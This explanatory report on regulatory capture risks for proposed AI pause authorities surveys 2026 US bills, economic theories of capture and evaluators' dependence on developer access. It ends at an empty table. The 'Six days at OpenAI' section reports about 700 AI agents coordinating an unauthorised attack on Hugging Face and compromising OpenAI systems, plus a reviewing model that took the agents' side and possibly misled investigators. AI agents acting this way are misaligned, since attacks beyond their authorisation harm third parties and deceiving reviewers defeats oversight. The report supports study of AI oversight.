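# Regulatory capture risks facing independent AI pause authorities

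## What is an AI pause authority, and what would capturing one mean?

An AI pause authority is a body with the power to order, or formally declare, a halt or slowdown in the development of frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the Chinese company Moonshot. The authority might be a government agency acting under a statute, or a private body that the companies set up and agree to obey.

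Interest in such a body grew in 2026 as AI systems took over more of the work of AI research. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. They feared that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They wrote that the world lacks the means to pace the frontier as a whole. That was still true in early December 2026, when no full pause authority existed.

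The US government has nonetheless improvised ways to hold back individual models. In June, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the demands excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). These interventions governed who could use a finished model and in what form. A pause authority would intervene earlier, by governing what a company may train.

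### The decisions that make up a pause

A pause authority has to decide whose models it examines. Most proposals set a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would count any company training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations as a frontier developer, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants to prohibit superintelligent AI, sets the threshold ten times lower. Its proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would require a licence for any training run above 10^25 operations, and a separate one for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. Developers below the threshold escape examination, so they have an incentive to influence where it is set.

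A pause threshold is the measured level of capability, risk or speed of progress at which a halt becomes due. Some thresholds leave much to judgement. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a two-step procedure in the July text. The largest developers would each have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor with a government licence. If that assessor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who would consider an emergency order. The decision would therefore depend first on the judgement of a private firm hired by the developer, and then on that of a cabinet member. ControlAI prefers flat prohibitions, for instance on AI systems that improve other AI systems, though somebody would still have to decide when a prohibition applied.

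The authority also has to decide who must pause. An order against one model stops one company while its competitors continue. An order covering all frontier developers is fairer, but a national law has limited reach abroad and a private agreement binds only its members. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a pause limited to American companies would leave serious competitors free to continue.

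The rules for resuming work get less attention than the rules for stopping it, but matter about as much. Under a licensing system, developers can't proceed until the regulator approves, and each week of delay costs them money. If an emergency order expires unless renewed, the regulator must act to keep the halt in place. Whoever decides that the danger has passed can reverse the decision of whoever declared it, or prolong the halt indefinitely.

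### The candidates of 2026

Seven American proposals and agreements come somewhere near this description. The table ranks them roughly by the furthest power that each would create.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Furthest power | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department | Limit the pace of development; block a release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Refuse approval for a release | Newly introduced in the Senate |
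| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Block a dangerous model | Revised version public; not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | Order emergency action against a dangerous system | Introduced in July; not law |
| White House draft order | A self-regulatory organisation | No power to halt made public | Stalled |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | A body set up by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | No enforcement powers set out | Launch planned by early 2027 |
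| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The companies themselves | None | Voluntary pledge, signed 29 September |

Only the SAFE AI Act would regulate AI development itself. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December (Targeted News Service). The bill would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) conclude in *The strongest AI bills yet* that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*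 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the Secretary would also have targeted emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

Whether that makes the Commerce Department a pause authority depends on how tightly it could set the bounds. Limiting growth to nearly zero would amount to a halt, but the sponsors have presented the bill as a set of safety requirements with an emergency power attached, and a court might interpret it that way. The distinction between a limit and a pause also matters politically. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but asks Congress for speed limits on AI that improves itself. Timing complicates the question further, because the emergency orders would be available almost at once, while most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

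The powers in the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act extend only to individual models. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release also distributed by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring approval before any advanced model could be sold or released to the public. Hashim and colleagues see it as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since the summer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original bill, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte, which would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Democrat Lori Trahan produced the revised version without Obernolte's formal support. It no longer overrides stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety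 standards, though the government could still block a dangerous model. Both bills leave testing to independent verification organisations.

An authority that could only block a model's release would leave the company free to keep using it in its own laboratories. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about that kind of use, with AI doing AI research. The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the Homeland Security Department could then order emergency action against systems capable of catastrophic harm. These powers cover systems that already exist and would not obviously prevent a company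 from training the next one.

Two of the remaining candidates are modelled on the self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms and derives its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was helping to develop an AI equivalent that would report to the SEC. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan the same month, with a board of independent technical experts to review models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but that the order then lost momentum.

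In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Nobody has said what it could do to a member that ignored it. It would be somewhat less like FINRA than the comparison suggests, because FINRA is overseen by a public agency and this body would not be.

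The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an even weaker restraint. President Trump signed it on 29 September with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives all the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The White House SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, but an auditor who reports to a company's board can only advise a halt.

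ControlAI's design is the one that describes a pause authority in the full sense. A panel of commissioners, roughly balanced between the parties and serving staggered terms, would lead an agency outside the Commerce Department. Developers would need the agency's permission before a large training run, and an AI Security Board could order the shutdown of dangerous models. Because ControlAI is an advocacy group, its blueprint should be read as advocacy.

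"Independent" can mean independent of AI developers or independent of the president. The SAFE AI Act would keep developers out of the decision but give much of it to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss. The Standards Authority would be free of the president's control, but it would be founded by the companies it might need to stop.

### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a group steers a regulator's decisions away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Scholars disagree about how broadly to define the term. In his review *Regulatory Capture* (2006), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó describes a narrow sense, in which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them, and a broad sense, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does, including how it sets taxes or writes laws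 on research.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought people used the word "capture" far too freely, so they defined it more narrowly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which they edited. Under their definition, regulation is captured when the regulated industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly moves it away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests, either in law or in how the law is applied. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to show a pattern, a loss to the public and an industry that worked to bring it about, not just a decision the industry liked. All this is hard to prove from outside.

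Carpenter and Moss's definition needs two adjustments before it fits a pause authority. First, they have the regulated industry in mind as the captor, but a pause authority could also fall under the influence of one developer acting against the others, of safety advocates, or of politicians. Dal Bó's broad reading includes all of these, but it treats nearly any influence as capture. It seems better to keep Carpenter and Moss's stricter tests and drop only the restriction on who the captor may be. Second, the definition should cover private bodies. Both definitions deal with regulation by the state, but if governments and customers come to rely on a Standards Authority's judgments, steering its decisions does much the same damage.

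The requirement of a pattern is harder to apply, because a pause authority might order only one halt in its entire existence. Its routine work would provide more evidence, including which tests it accepts, which exemptions it grants, and how often and in which direction it moves a threshold.

Carpenter and Moss's phrase "in law" covers capture that happens while legislators are still writing the statute, in which case honest officials will go on to apply rules that already favour someone. Hashim (2026) made a charge of this sort in October in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writing that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers arguably made it harder in law to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Circulating a draft is ordinary lobbying, but it would become evidence of capture if Congress enacted such a text at the public's expense and because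 of the company's efforts.

Lobbying is an attempt to persuade, and regulators often learn from it. Hassabis was lobbying when he arranged to meet policymakers in Washington to promote his plan for a standards body, and they remained free to turn him down. A regulator is captured when its decisions have come to serve the industry it oversees.

Bribery also differs from capture in that taking money for a decision is a crime, and one official can commit it without the agency as a whole being biased. Capture needs no payment and may break no law. It can work through shared outlook, social ties and status, which researchers call cultural capture, and the officials may sincerely believe that they are serving the public.

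Because a captured official can be sincere, honest deference to expertise is the hardest of the neighbouring cases to distinguish from capture. Suppose a test suggests that a model can hide its abilities, and the developer's engineers explain that the test was faulty. If the explanation holds up, an official who accepts it has done the job properly, even if the decision pleases the developer. A useful question is whether the official would have accepted the same explanation from an outsider and rejected a poor one from the same engineers. This is difficult to check for frontier models, because the people who know most about a model usually work for the company that trained it.

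Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than it would be with none. They call it strong when the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing the agency and its policy altogether. A weakly captured pause authority might halt a dangerous training run a month late, while a strongly captured one might certify every model it reviews, and legislators and customers might stop asking questions because they trust the certificate. Weak capture is a reason to repair an agency, and critics who treat every sign of influence as strong capture will recommend abolishing bodies that still do some good.

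### Three ways a captured authority could go wrong

Most complaints about capture concern regulators that are too lenient, but an authority with the power to stop an industry can also do harm by being too strict.

A *blocked pause* is a halt that the evidence warrants but the authority does not order. For example, a model passes the threshold for automating AI research, but after weeks of meetings with its developer, the authority reclassifies the result as a measurement error.

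In a *selective pause*, the authority designs a halt to hurt some developers and spare others. For example, it might forbid new training runs above a certain size a month after the market leader has finished one.

An *unwarranted pause* is a halt that the authority orders or prolongs beyond what the evidence supports. For example, officials who oppose any further development might keep adding conditions for lifting a halt after the developer has fixed the fault that led to it.

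Each of these outcomes can also result from honest error. A bad test can miss a real danger, and a cautious official can wait too long in good faith. The outcome counts as capture only if some group's efforts produced it.

Nobody has yet run a pause authority, so evidence about capture has to come by analogy from regulators in aviation, credit rating, medicines, banking and auditing. The analogy is imperfect. An aviation regulator, for example, has a long record of flights and accidents to work with, while a pause authority would have to act against harms that have not yet occurred. The analogy is closest in routine regulatory work, where an agency depends on a company for information, hires the company's former employees and needs a source of funding.

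## Why would such a body attract capture?

A halt would impose large, immediate losses on a handful of companies, while everyone would share its benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such an imbalance favours the few. Lobbying takes money and effort, but a policy benefits every member of a group whether or not they helped to win it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. In a group of millions, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so most people contribute nothing. Half a dozen companies with billions of dollars at stake can organise much more easily, because each would notice if another stopped paying its share, and some would find it worthwhile to lobby alone.

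George Stigler based his account of regulation on this logic in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He proposed that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and is the main beneficiary, whereas many economists then assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. He described a kind of market in which political parties provide industries with the state's power to compel in return for votes and resources. Voters seldom interfere, because learning about a policy takes effort and most policies do each of them little harm. A legislator who denies ten large industries their favours can expect all ten to support an opponent, and can't count on the public's gratitude.

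Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to them. He expected states to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railways mostly carried freight too far for trucks to compete, and where the roads were good. Data from the 48 states fitted these expectations. The three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His study of when states began to license 11 occupations gave weaker results. More than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, and Stigler conceded that the findings were not robust. The article offered a plausible mechanism with modest evidence. Although it is now the standard reference for regulatory capture, it never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese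 point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

The railways wanted the truck limits, whereas most developers would want to avoid a pause. A developer that expected to gain from stopping its rivals would be in the railways' position. Stigler regarded burdensome regulation, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptional, but he thought that the same political forces explained it. For companies that don't want to stop, his theory predicts a weak statute or an authority that rarely uses its powers, either of which would block a pause.

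The public's stake is also harder to call small. Stigler put the cost of oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more, roughly $25 for each American at the time. Someone who believes that AI could cause a global catastrophe has far more than $25 to lose. Olson's problem remains, since one citizen's efforts still won't decide the outcome, but Stigler's description of the uninterested voter fits only people who think the danger is remote.

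### Competing groups and compromise

In "Toward a More General Theory of Regulation" (1976), the economist Sam Peltzman asked why regulators so often give industries less than they want. In his model, an official sets a price to win as much political support as possible. A higher price gains support from the industry but loses support among customers. The official raises the price until a further small increase would lose as much support as it gained. That point normally lies between the competitive price and the monopoly price, so the industry benefits from regulation but gets less than it wants.

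The same reasoning can apply to the length of a halt. Each additional day might please voters who fear AI and anger developers, their investors and their customers. An official in Peltzman's model would choose the length at which another day would lose as much support as it gained, which would probably mean a short halt with exemptions.

A compromise on prices gives each side part of what it wants, but a compromise on the length of a pause may not. If engineers need three months to fix a dangerous fault, a six-week halt could impose half the cost and provide almost none of the safety. Peltzman's theory gives more reason than Stigler's to expect that the authority would act at all, but little reason to expect that a pause would last long enough.

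Gary Becker's "A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence" (1983) added a reason to expect the better policy to win sometimes. In his model, groups spend money and effort on political pressure, and what one group gains, others must pay for. Policies also waste resources. The more a policy wastes, the more its victims lose for every dollar its supporters gain, and the harder the victims fight, which puts wasteful policies at a disadvantage. An unwarranted pause would destroy a great deal of value for little public benefit, so it should provoke strong resistance. Blocking a warranted pause could be even more wasteful, but the people it would harm might not know about the danger, in which case they wouldn't push for the pause.

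Later economists have been wary of treating capture as inevitable. The introduction to ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that powerful private groups distort government action, but rejects the conclusion that regulation always does more harm than the problem it addresses. Peltzman has also moved to a less absolute version of Stigler's claim. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises his view that rules can improve safety on balance and still favour large companies. For instance, drug trials are expensive, and established manufacturers can afford them more easily than small innovators.

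### Where a pause fits

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson predicted which kind of contest a policy will produce by whether its costs and benefits each fall on a small group or on the whole population. The table applies his four categories to AI.

| Wilson's category | Who benefits | Who pays | An AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client politics | A small group | The public | Protecting developers from lawsuits |
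| Entrepreneurial politics | The public | A small group | Halting all frontier developers |
| Interest-group politics | A small group | Another small group | Halting one developer while its rivals continue |
| Majoritarian politics | The public | The public | A long halt that also slows services most people use |

A general halt belongs mainly to entrepreneurial politics. Wilson named the category after the people who make such policies possible, usually campaigners or legislators who use a scandal or disaster to rouse a public that would otherwise stay unorganised. Car safety law in the 1960s, with Ralph Nader as the campaigner, is an American example. An agency created this way faces a hostile industry from the start. Five years later, the industry will still have lawyers working on the issue, but the campaigner may have moved on to another cause and voters may have lost interest.

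The category can change after the statute passes. Exemption decisions would divide developers and turn the contest into interest-group politics. A safety certificate that protected its holder from lawsuits would be closer to client politics, and companies might then defend the authority they had opposed.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses Olson and Stigler to argue that new AI laws will tend to serve large technology companies, because incumbents gain from badly designed restrictions while the public loses. He concludes that legislators should rely mostly on general law, such as liability for harm. His argument fits a licensing rule that keeps small competitors out, but is less convincing for a halt to frontier training, where the largest companies would lose first and most. Liability also compensates people only after an injury, which is of limited use against a catastrophe.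 Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a single government regulator partly on similar political grounds, but would replace it with several competing private bodies under government oversight. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from some lawsuits. No one body would be the sole target for influence, but the bodies might compete to be lenient, so Ball includes safeguards against this.

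### What silence is worth

Peltzman and Becker's models assume that people know the relevant facts and compete over who gains. A pause would depend on facts that very few people know, such as whether a model has reached a danger threshold. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988 working paper, published 1991) models capture as a result of this kind of hidden information. Tirole won the 2014 Nobel prize in economics, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) lists the modelling of capture among the most significant advances in Laffont and Tirole's work on regulation.

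Their model consists of a monopoly, an agency and Congress. The monopoly knows whether its costs are low or high. Congress doesn't, so a low-cost monopoly can pretend to have high costs and keep the extra money it receives. The agency investigates on Congress's behalf and sometimes discovers the true costs. It can't forge evidence, but it can hide what it found and report that it found nothing. A low-cost monopoly would pay the agency to do this, up to the amount it would lose from an honest report.

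To apply the model to a pause, replace the firm's costs with the danger of its model. Suppose that an evaluator discovers that a system has passed a pause threshold, and must either report this or call the test inconclusive. Let *S* be the amount that the developer gains if the finding stays hidden. The developer can't simply hand over the money. It has to use indirect favours, such as the prospect of a job, and these are usually worth less to the official than they cost to provide. The risk of prosecution or disgrace makes them less attractive still. If each dollar of benefit to the official costs the developer 1 + *k* dollars, the most it can profitably offer is a benefit worth *S*/(1 + *k*). Collusion therefore fails when the official's reward for reporting, *R*, is at least that large:

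*R* ≥ *S* / (1 + *k*)

In Laffont and Tirole's version, *R* is extra income from Congress. For a real official it could include promotion, professional reputation and the satisfaction of doing the job properly.

The inequality suggests three ways to protect an authority: increase the reward for honesty, make favours more costly to deliver, or reduce what the developer gains from silence. Laffont and Tirole put most weight on the third. In their model, Congress accepts a less efficient contract with the firm because it leaves less profit to hide. This prevents bribery, but the public still gets worse regulation because of the threat of it. A clean record therefore wouldn't prove that the threat of capture had done no harm. An authority might, for example, order only brief halts because longer ones would give developers too much reason to bribe its officials.

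In this model, groups gain influence by getting officials to hide information, so a group has more power when it benefits from ignorance. A developer that fears a halt benefits when officials conceal evidence of danger, while a safety group that wants the halt benefits when they publish it and has no reason to buy their silence. If a later test shows that the danger has passed, the positions reverse, and a group that wanted the halt to continue would gain from hiding the result, as would a competitor still free to train. However, the model assumes that officials can conceal evidence but can't invent it, and ambiguous AI tests may also leave room to exaggerate a danger.

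Laffont and Tirole also argue that opposing groups don't necessarily cancel each other out. They add to the model environmentalists who want the monopoly to produce less so that it pollutes less. Both sides can benefit from an uninformed Congress, because the firm keeps more profit and output falls. Giving the environmentalists more power then raises the firm's profit. But this result assumes that the firm must keep operating. They note that stronger environmentalists may well hurt the firm if the government can shut it down, and a pause authority would have something close to that power.

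#### A 30-day halt at Anthropic

Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is about $5.5 billion every 30 days. If a 30-day halt cost the company a tenth of its revenue for the period, *S* would be about $550 million.

If Anthropic had to spend $10 on favours to give an official $1 of benefit (*k* = 9), the reward for honest reporting would still have to be worth $55 million. For the required reward to fall to $1 million, the company would have to spend about $550 per dollar of benefit. No civil service pays bonuses this large, so an authority would have to rely on officials' integrity, a high risk of exposure, and arrangements that stop any one person from suppressing a result.

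A developer is also unlikely to spend the money on bribes. It could lawfully spend 5% of the $550 million at stake in the example, or about $27 million, on lawyers, consultants and new experiments to dispute a single test. Congress allowed up to $10 million in the 2024 fiscal year for the US AI Safety Institute, the evaluator that the Commerce Department later renamed CAISI. The amount at stake is 55 times that budget, and would still be more than five times as large if the budget had since grown tenfold. An evaluator with $10 million for the whole year would struggle to respond to every challenge, even if all its officials were honest.

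The 10% loss is an assumption, and the real figure could be much higher or lower. A halt to training wouldn't stop a company from selling its existing models, so revenue might hardly fall in the first month. The larger cost would probably come later, if rivals released better models during the halt or investors decided that further halts were likely. A halt that applied to every developer would reduce the competitive loss. Profit could fall by less than revenue if the halt also cut expenses, but a company already committed to paying for computers would save little by leaving them idle.

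The calculation leaves out the danger itself, which lowers the value of silence. If the finding is correct, a developer that conceals it risks lawsuits, prosecution and a disaster that could destroy the company. Managers who take that risk seriously might prefer a halt. The example also assumes that the evaluator is one person who can hide a result permanently. In practice, several people might know about it, any of them could speak out, and a second test might reveal the same fault a month later. The example shows how much money could depend on one official's silence, but it doesn't imply that Anthropic would try to buy it.

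### How AI companies exert influence

The models explain why companies would seek influence better than they explain how. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The participants included current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of channels through which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

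| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards certain problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers who in turn advise policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
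| Media capture | Influence journalists and what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Contribute to campaigns or offer favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt official work | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Six other channels each came up in six or fewer interviews: the revolving door, private threats, shared group identity, personal networks, public relations, and influence over private regulators such as auditors.

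The most frequently mentioned channels involve ideas and information, while money given to politicians came well down the list. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue over technical details, where they know more than officials and can produce more data. Another participant thought the period before anyone drafts a law might be the most important, because early decisions about how to frame a problem shape what follows. For a pause authority, the equivalent would be the months in which it decides what counts as a dangerous capability and which tests can detect one. Developers would have a further advantage if they controlled evaluators' access to their models.

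Most participants worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost billions of dollars. This supports the prediction of a blocked pause, but not conclusively. The sample was small and not random, the list of channels may have prompted some answers, and the counts show in how many interviews a channel came up, not how much it changed policy. The interviews also took place before the United States had any general-purpose AI regulation to enforce. Most participants didn't believe that American AI policy had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that it had.

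The written evidence differs from the interviews. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals concerning AI. If companies used these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material, their submissions should contain more of it than other people's. But for comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to control what regulators know. This fits with the fact that only one interviewed expert mentioned information overload. However, citations don't show whether officials believed the evidence, and private meetings leave no comparable record.

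### Would public attention protect it?

Stigler's theory depends on voters who aren't paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper concluded that business influence weakens as an issue becomes more prominent. He compared political fights over corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while the subject remained obscure. Few voters cared, so politicians had little to gain from learning the details, and both they and journalists deferred to business expertise. On executive pay, which made the public angry, managers had much less control.

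An order to stop training frontier models would be front-page news, so developers would have to defend their position in public, and a politician who helped them could lose votes. Publicity would also raise Laffont and Tirole's *k*, because favours are riskier when reporters are looking for them. Culpepper's finding therefore gives some reason to expect that an authority could resist pressure to cancel a halt in the days after announcing it.

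Most of the decisions that lead to a halt would receive no such attention. Few voters will follow an argument about whether evaluators gave a model enough attempts at a task, yet it may determine whether the result passes the threshold. If the authority accepts the developer's objection to the test, it has nothing to announce. A developer could therefore block a pause entirely out of public view, where business has an advantage, even in a country where people talk about AI every day. An unwarranted pause would be much harder to overlook because the companies losing money would publicise it.

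Public attention can also help developers. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared that AI companies would copy Uber, which sent political appeals directly to its customers. A developer could tell millions of users that a regulator was about to delay the product they relied on. The managers Culpepper studied had no comparable audience when they argued about takeover law. Public interest would probably also fade if a halt lasted for months without a visible disaster, while developers' losses kept growing. The decision to end the halt would then get less public attention than the decision to begin it.

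## Can it judge models it sees only with the developers' permission?

An authority would need evidence to justify a halt, but most of that evidence is on the developer's computers and concerns models that few people outside the company have used. In 2026, independent evaluators saw such evidence when a developer invited them, on terms the developer had agreed to.

### What an authority would need to see

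| Evidence | What it could establish | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal models | Whether an unreleased system has dangerous abilities | The developer, which can also shut a model down |
| Training runs | How a model acquired its behaviour, and how capable the next one may be | The developer; a cloud provider may know how much computing power a run uses |
| Safeguards | Whether monitoring and security would catch a misbehaving model | The developer; outsiders can test only the defences around released products |
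| Incident logs | What a model did, and how often | The developer, and sometimes the victim |
| Research speed | Whether AI is accelerating AI development | The developer; outsiders can track only the models it releases |

Public information can mislead an authority about how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had kept its old pace apart from one jump. Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models ruled this out. An authority that could examine only released products might not learn that a developer had passed a pause threshold until months later.

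METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has described what investigators need after an AI system misbehaves. According to The Decoder, the list includes complete transcripts, staff interviews, the ability to search training data for similar incidents, and the ability to run every model involved. A transcript records only what a model did once, so investigators have to run the model again to learn whether it would do the same, or something worse, in a slightly different situation.

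### Six days at OpenAI

METR soon had a chance to compare this list with what a developer would provide. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking benchmark took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

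The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. When the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and the number of transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. An authority considering a halt would need those answers most. A better test might be enough if the fault was confined to one badly designed test, but a tendency that arises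 in training could justify stopping the next training run.

The researchers couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented outsiders from experimenting on the model. To read so many long transcripts in six days, the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was behind most of the remaining agents. Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

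OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them into the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. The researchers kept the right to describe the terms of the engagement, and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers could therefore see many of the investigation's limits.

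### The price of a harsh finding

An evaluator that depends on developers' invitations has to consider whether it will be invited back. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies. They knew their investigation might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and this affected judgement calls they made during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They don't specify which judgement calls were affected or by how much, but the footnote is direct evidence that dependence on access can influence a report even when its writers are trying to be candid.

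Laffont and Tirole's model helps explain why this kind of influence is so cheap. In their model, a company pays more for each favour than it is worth to the official, but access can cost a developer much less than it is worth to an evaluator. Suppose a week inside a developer costs the company $50,000 in staff time but is worth $500,000 to the evaluator's research. The favour then costs a tenth of what it is worth, so *k* is −0.9. The developer breaks no law by offering or withholding access, and never has to state a threat. Even an evaluator who cares only about preventing a catastrophe may soften a report on this year's model to keep access to next year's, which could be more dangerous.

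Some evidence suggests that evaluators can criticise a company and keep their access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR published its original review beside a version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the original to readers. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access.

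METR's experience in May involved one company and one evaluator, and the review didn't stop anyone from training anything. A finding that triggered a halt would hurt the developer far more than an embarrassing review, so we can't infer from this case how a developer would respond to such a finding.

### The most access and the most redaction

Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers changed considerably during the autumn. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic gave it information that included scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration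 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much greater access to the company.

| METR's work, by publication date | What it rested on | The company's power over the text | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
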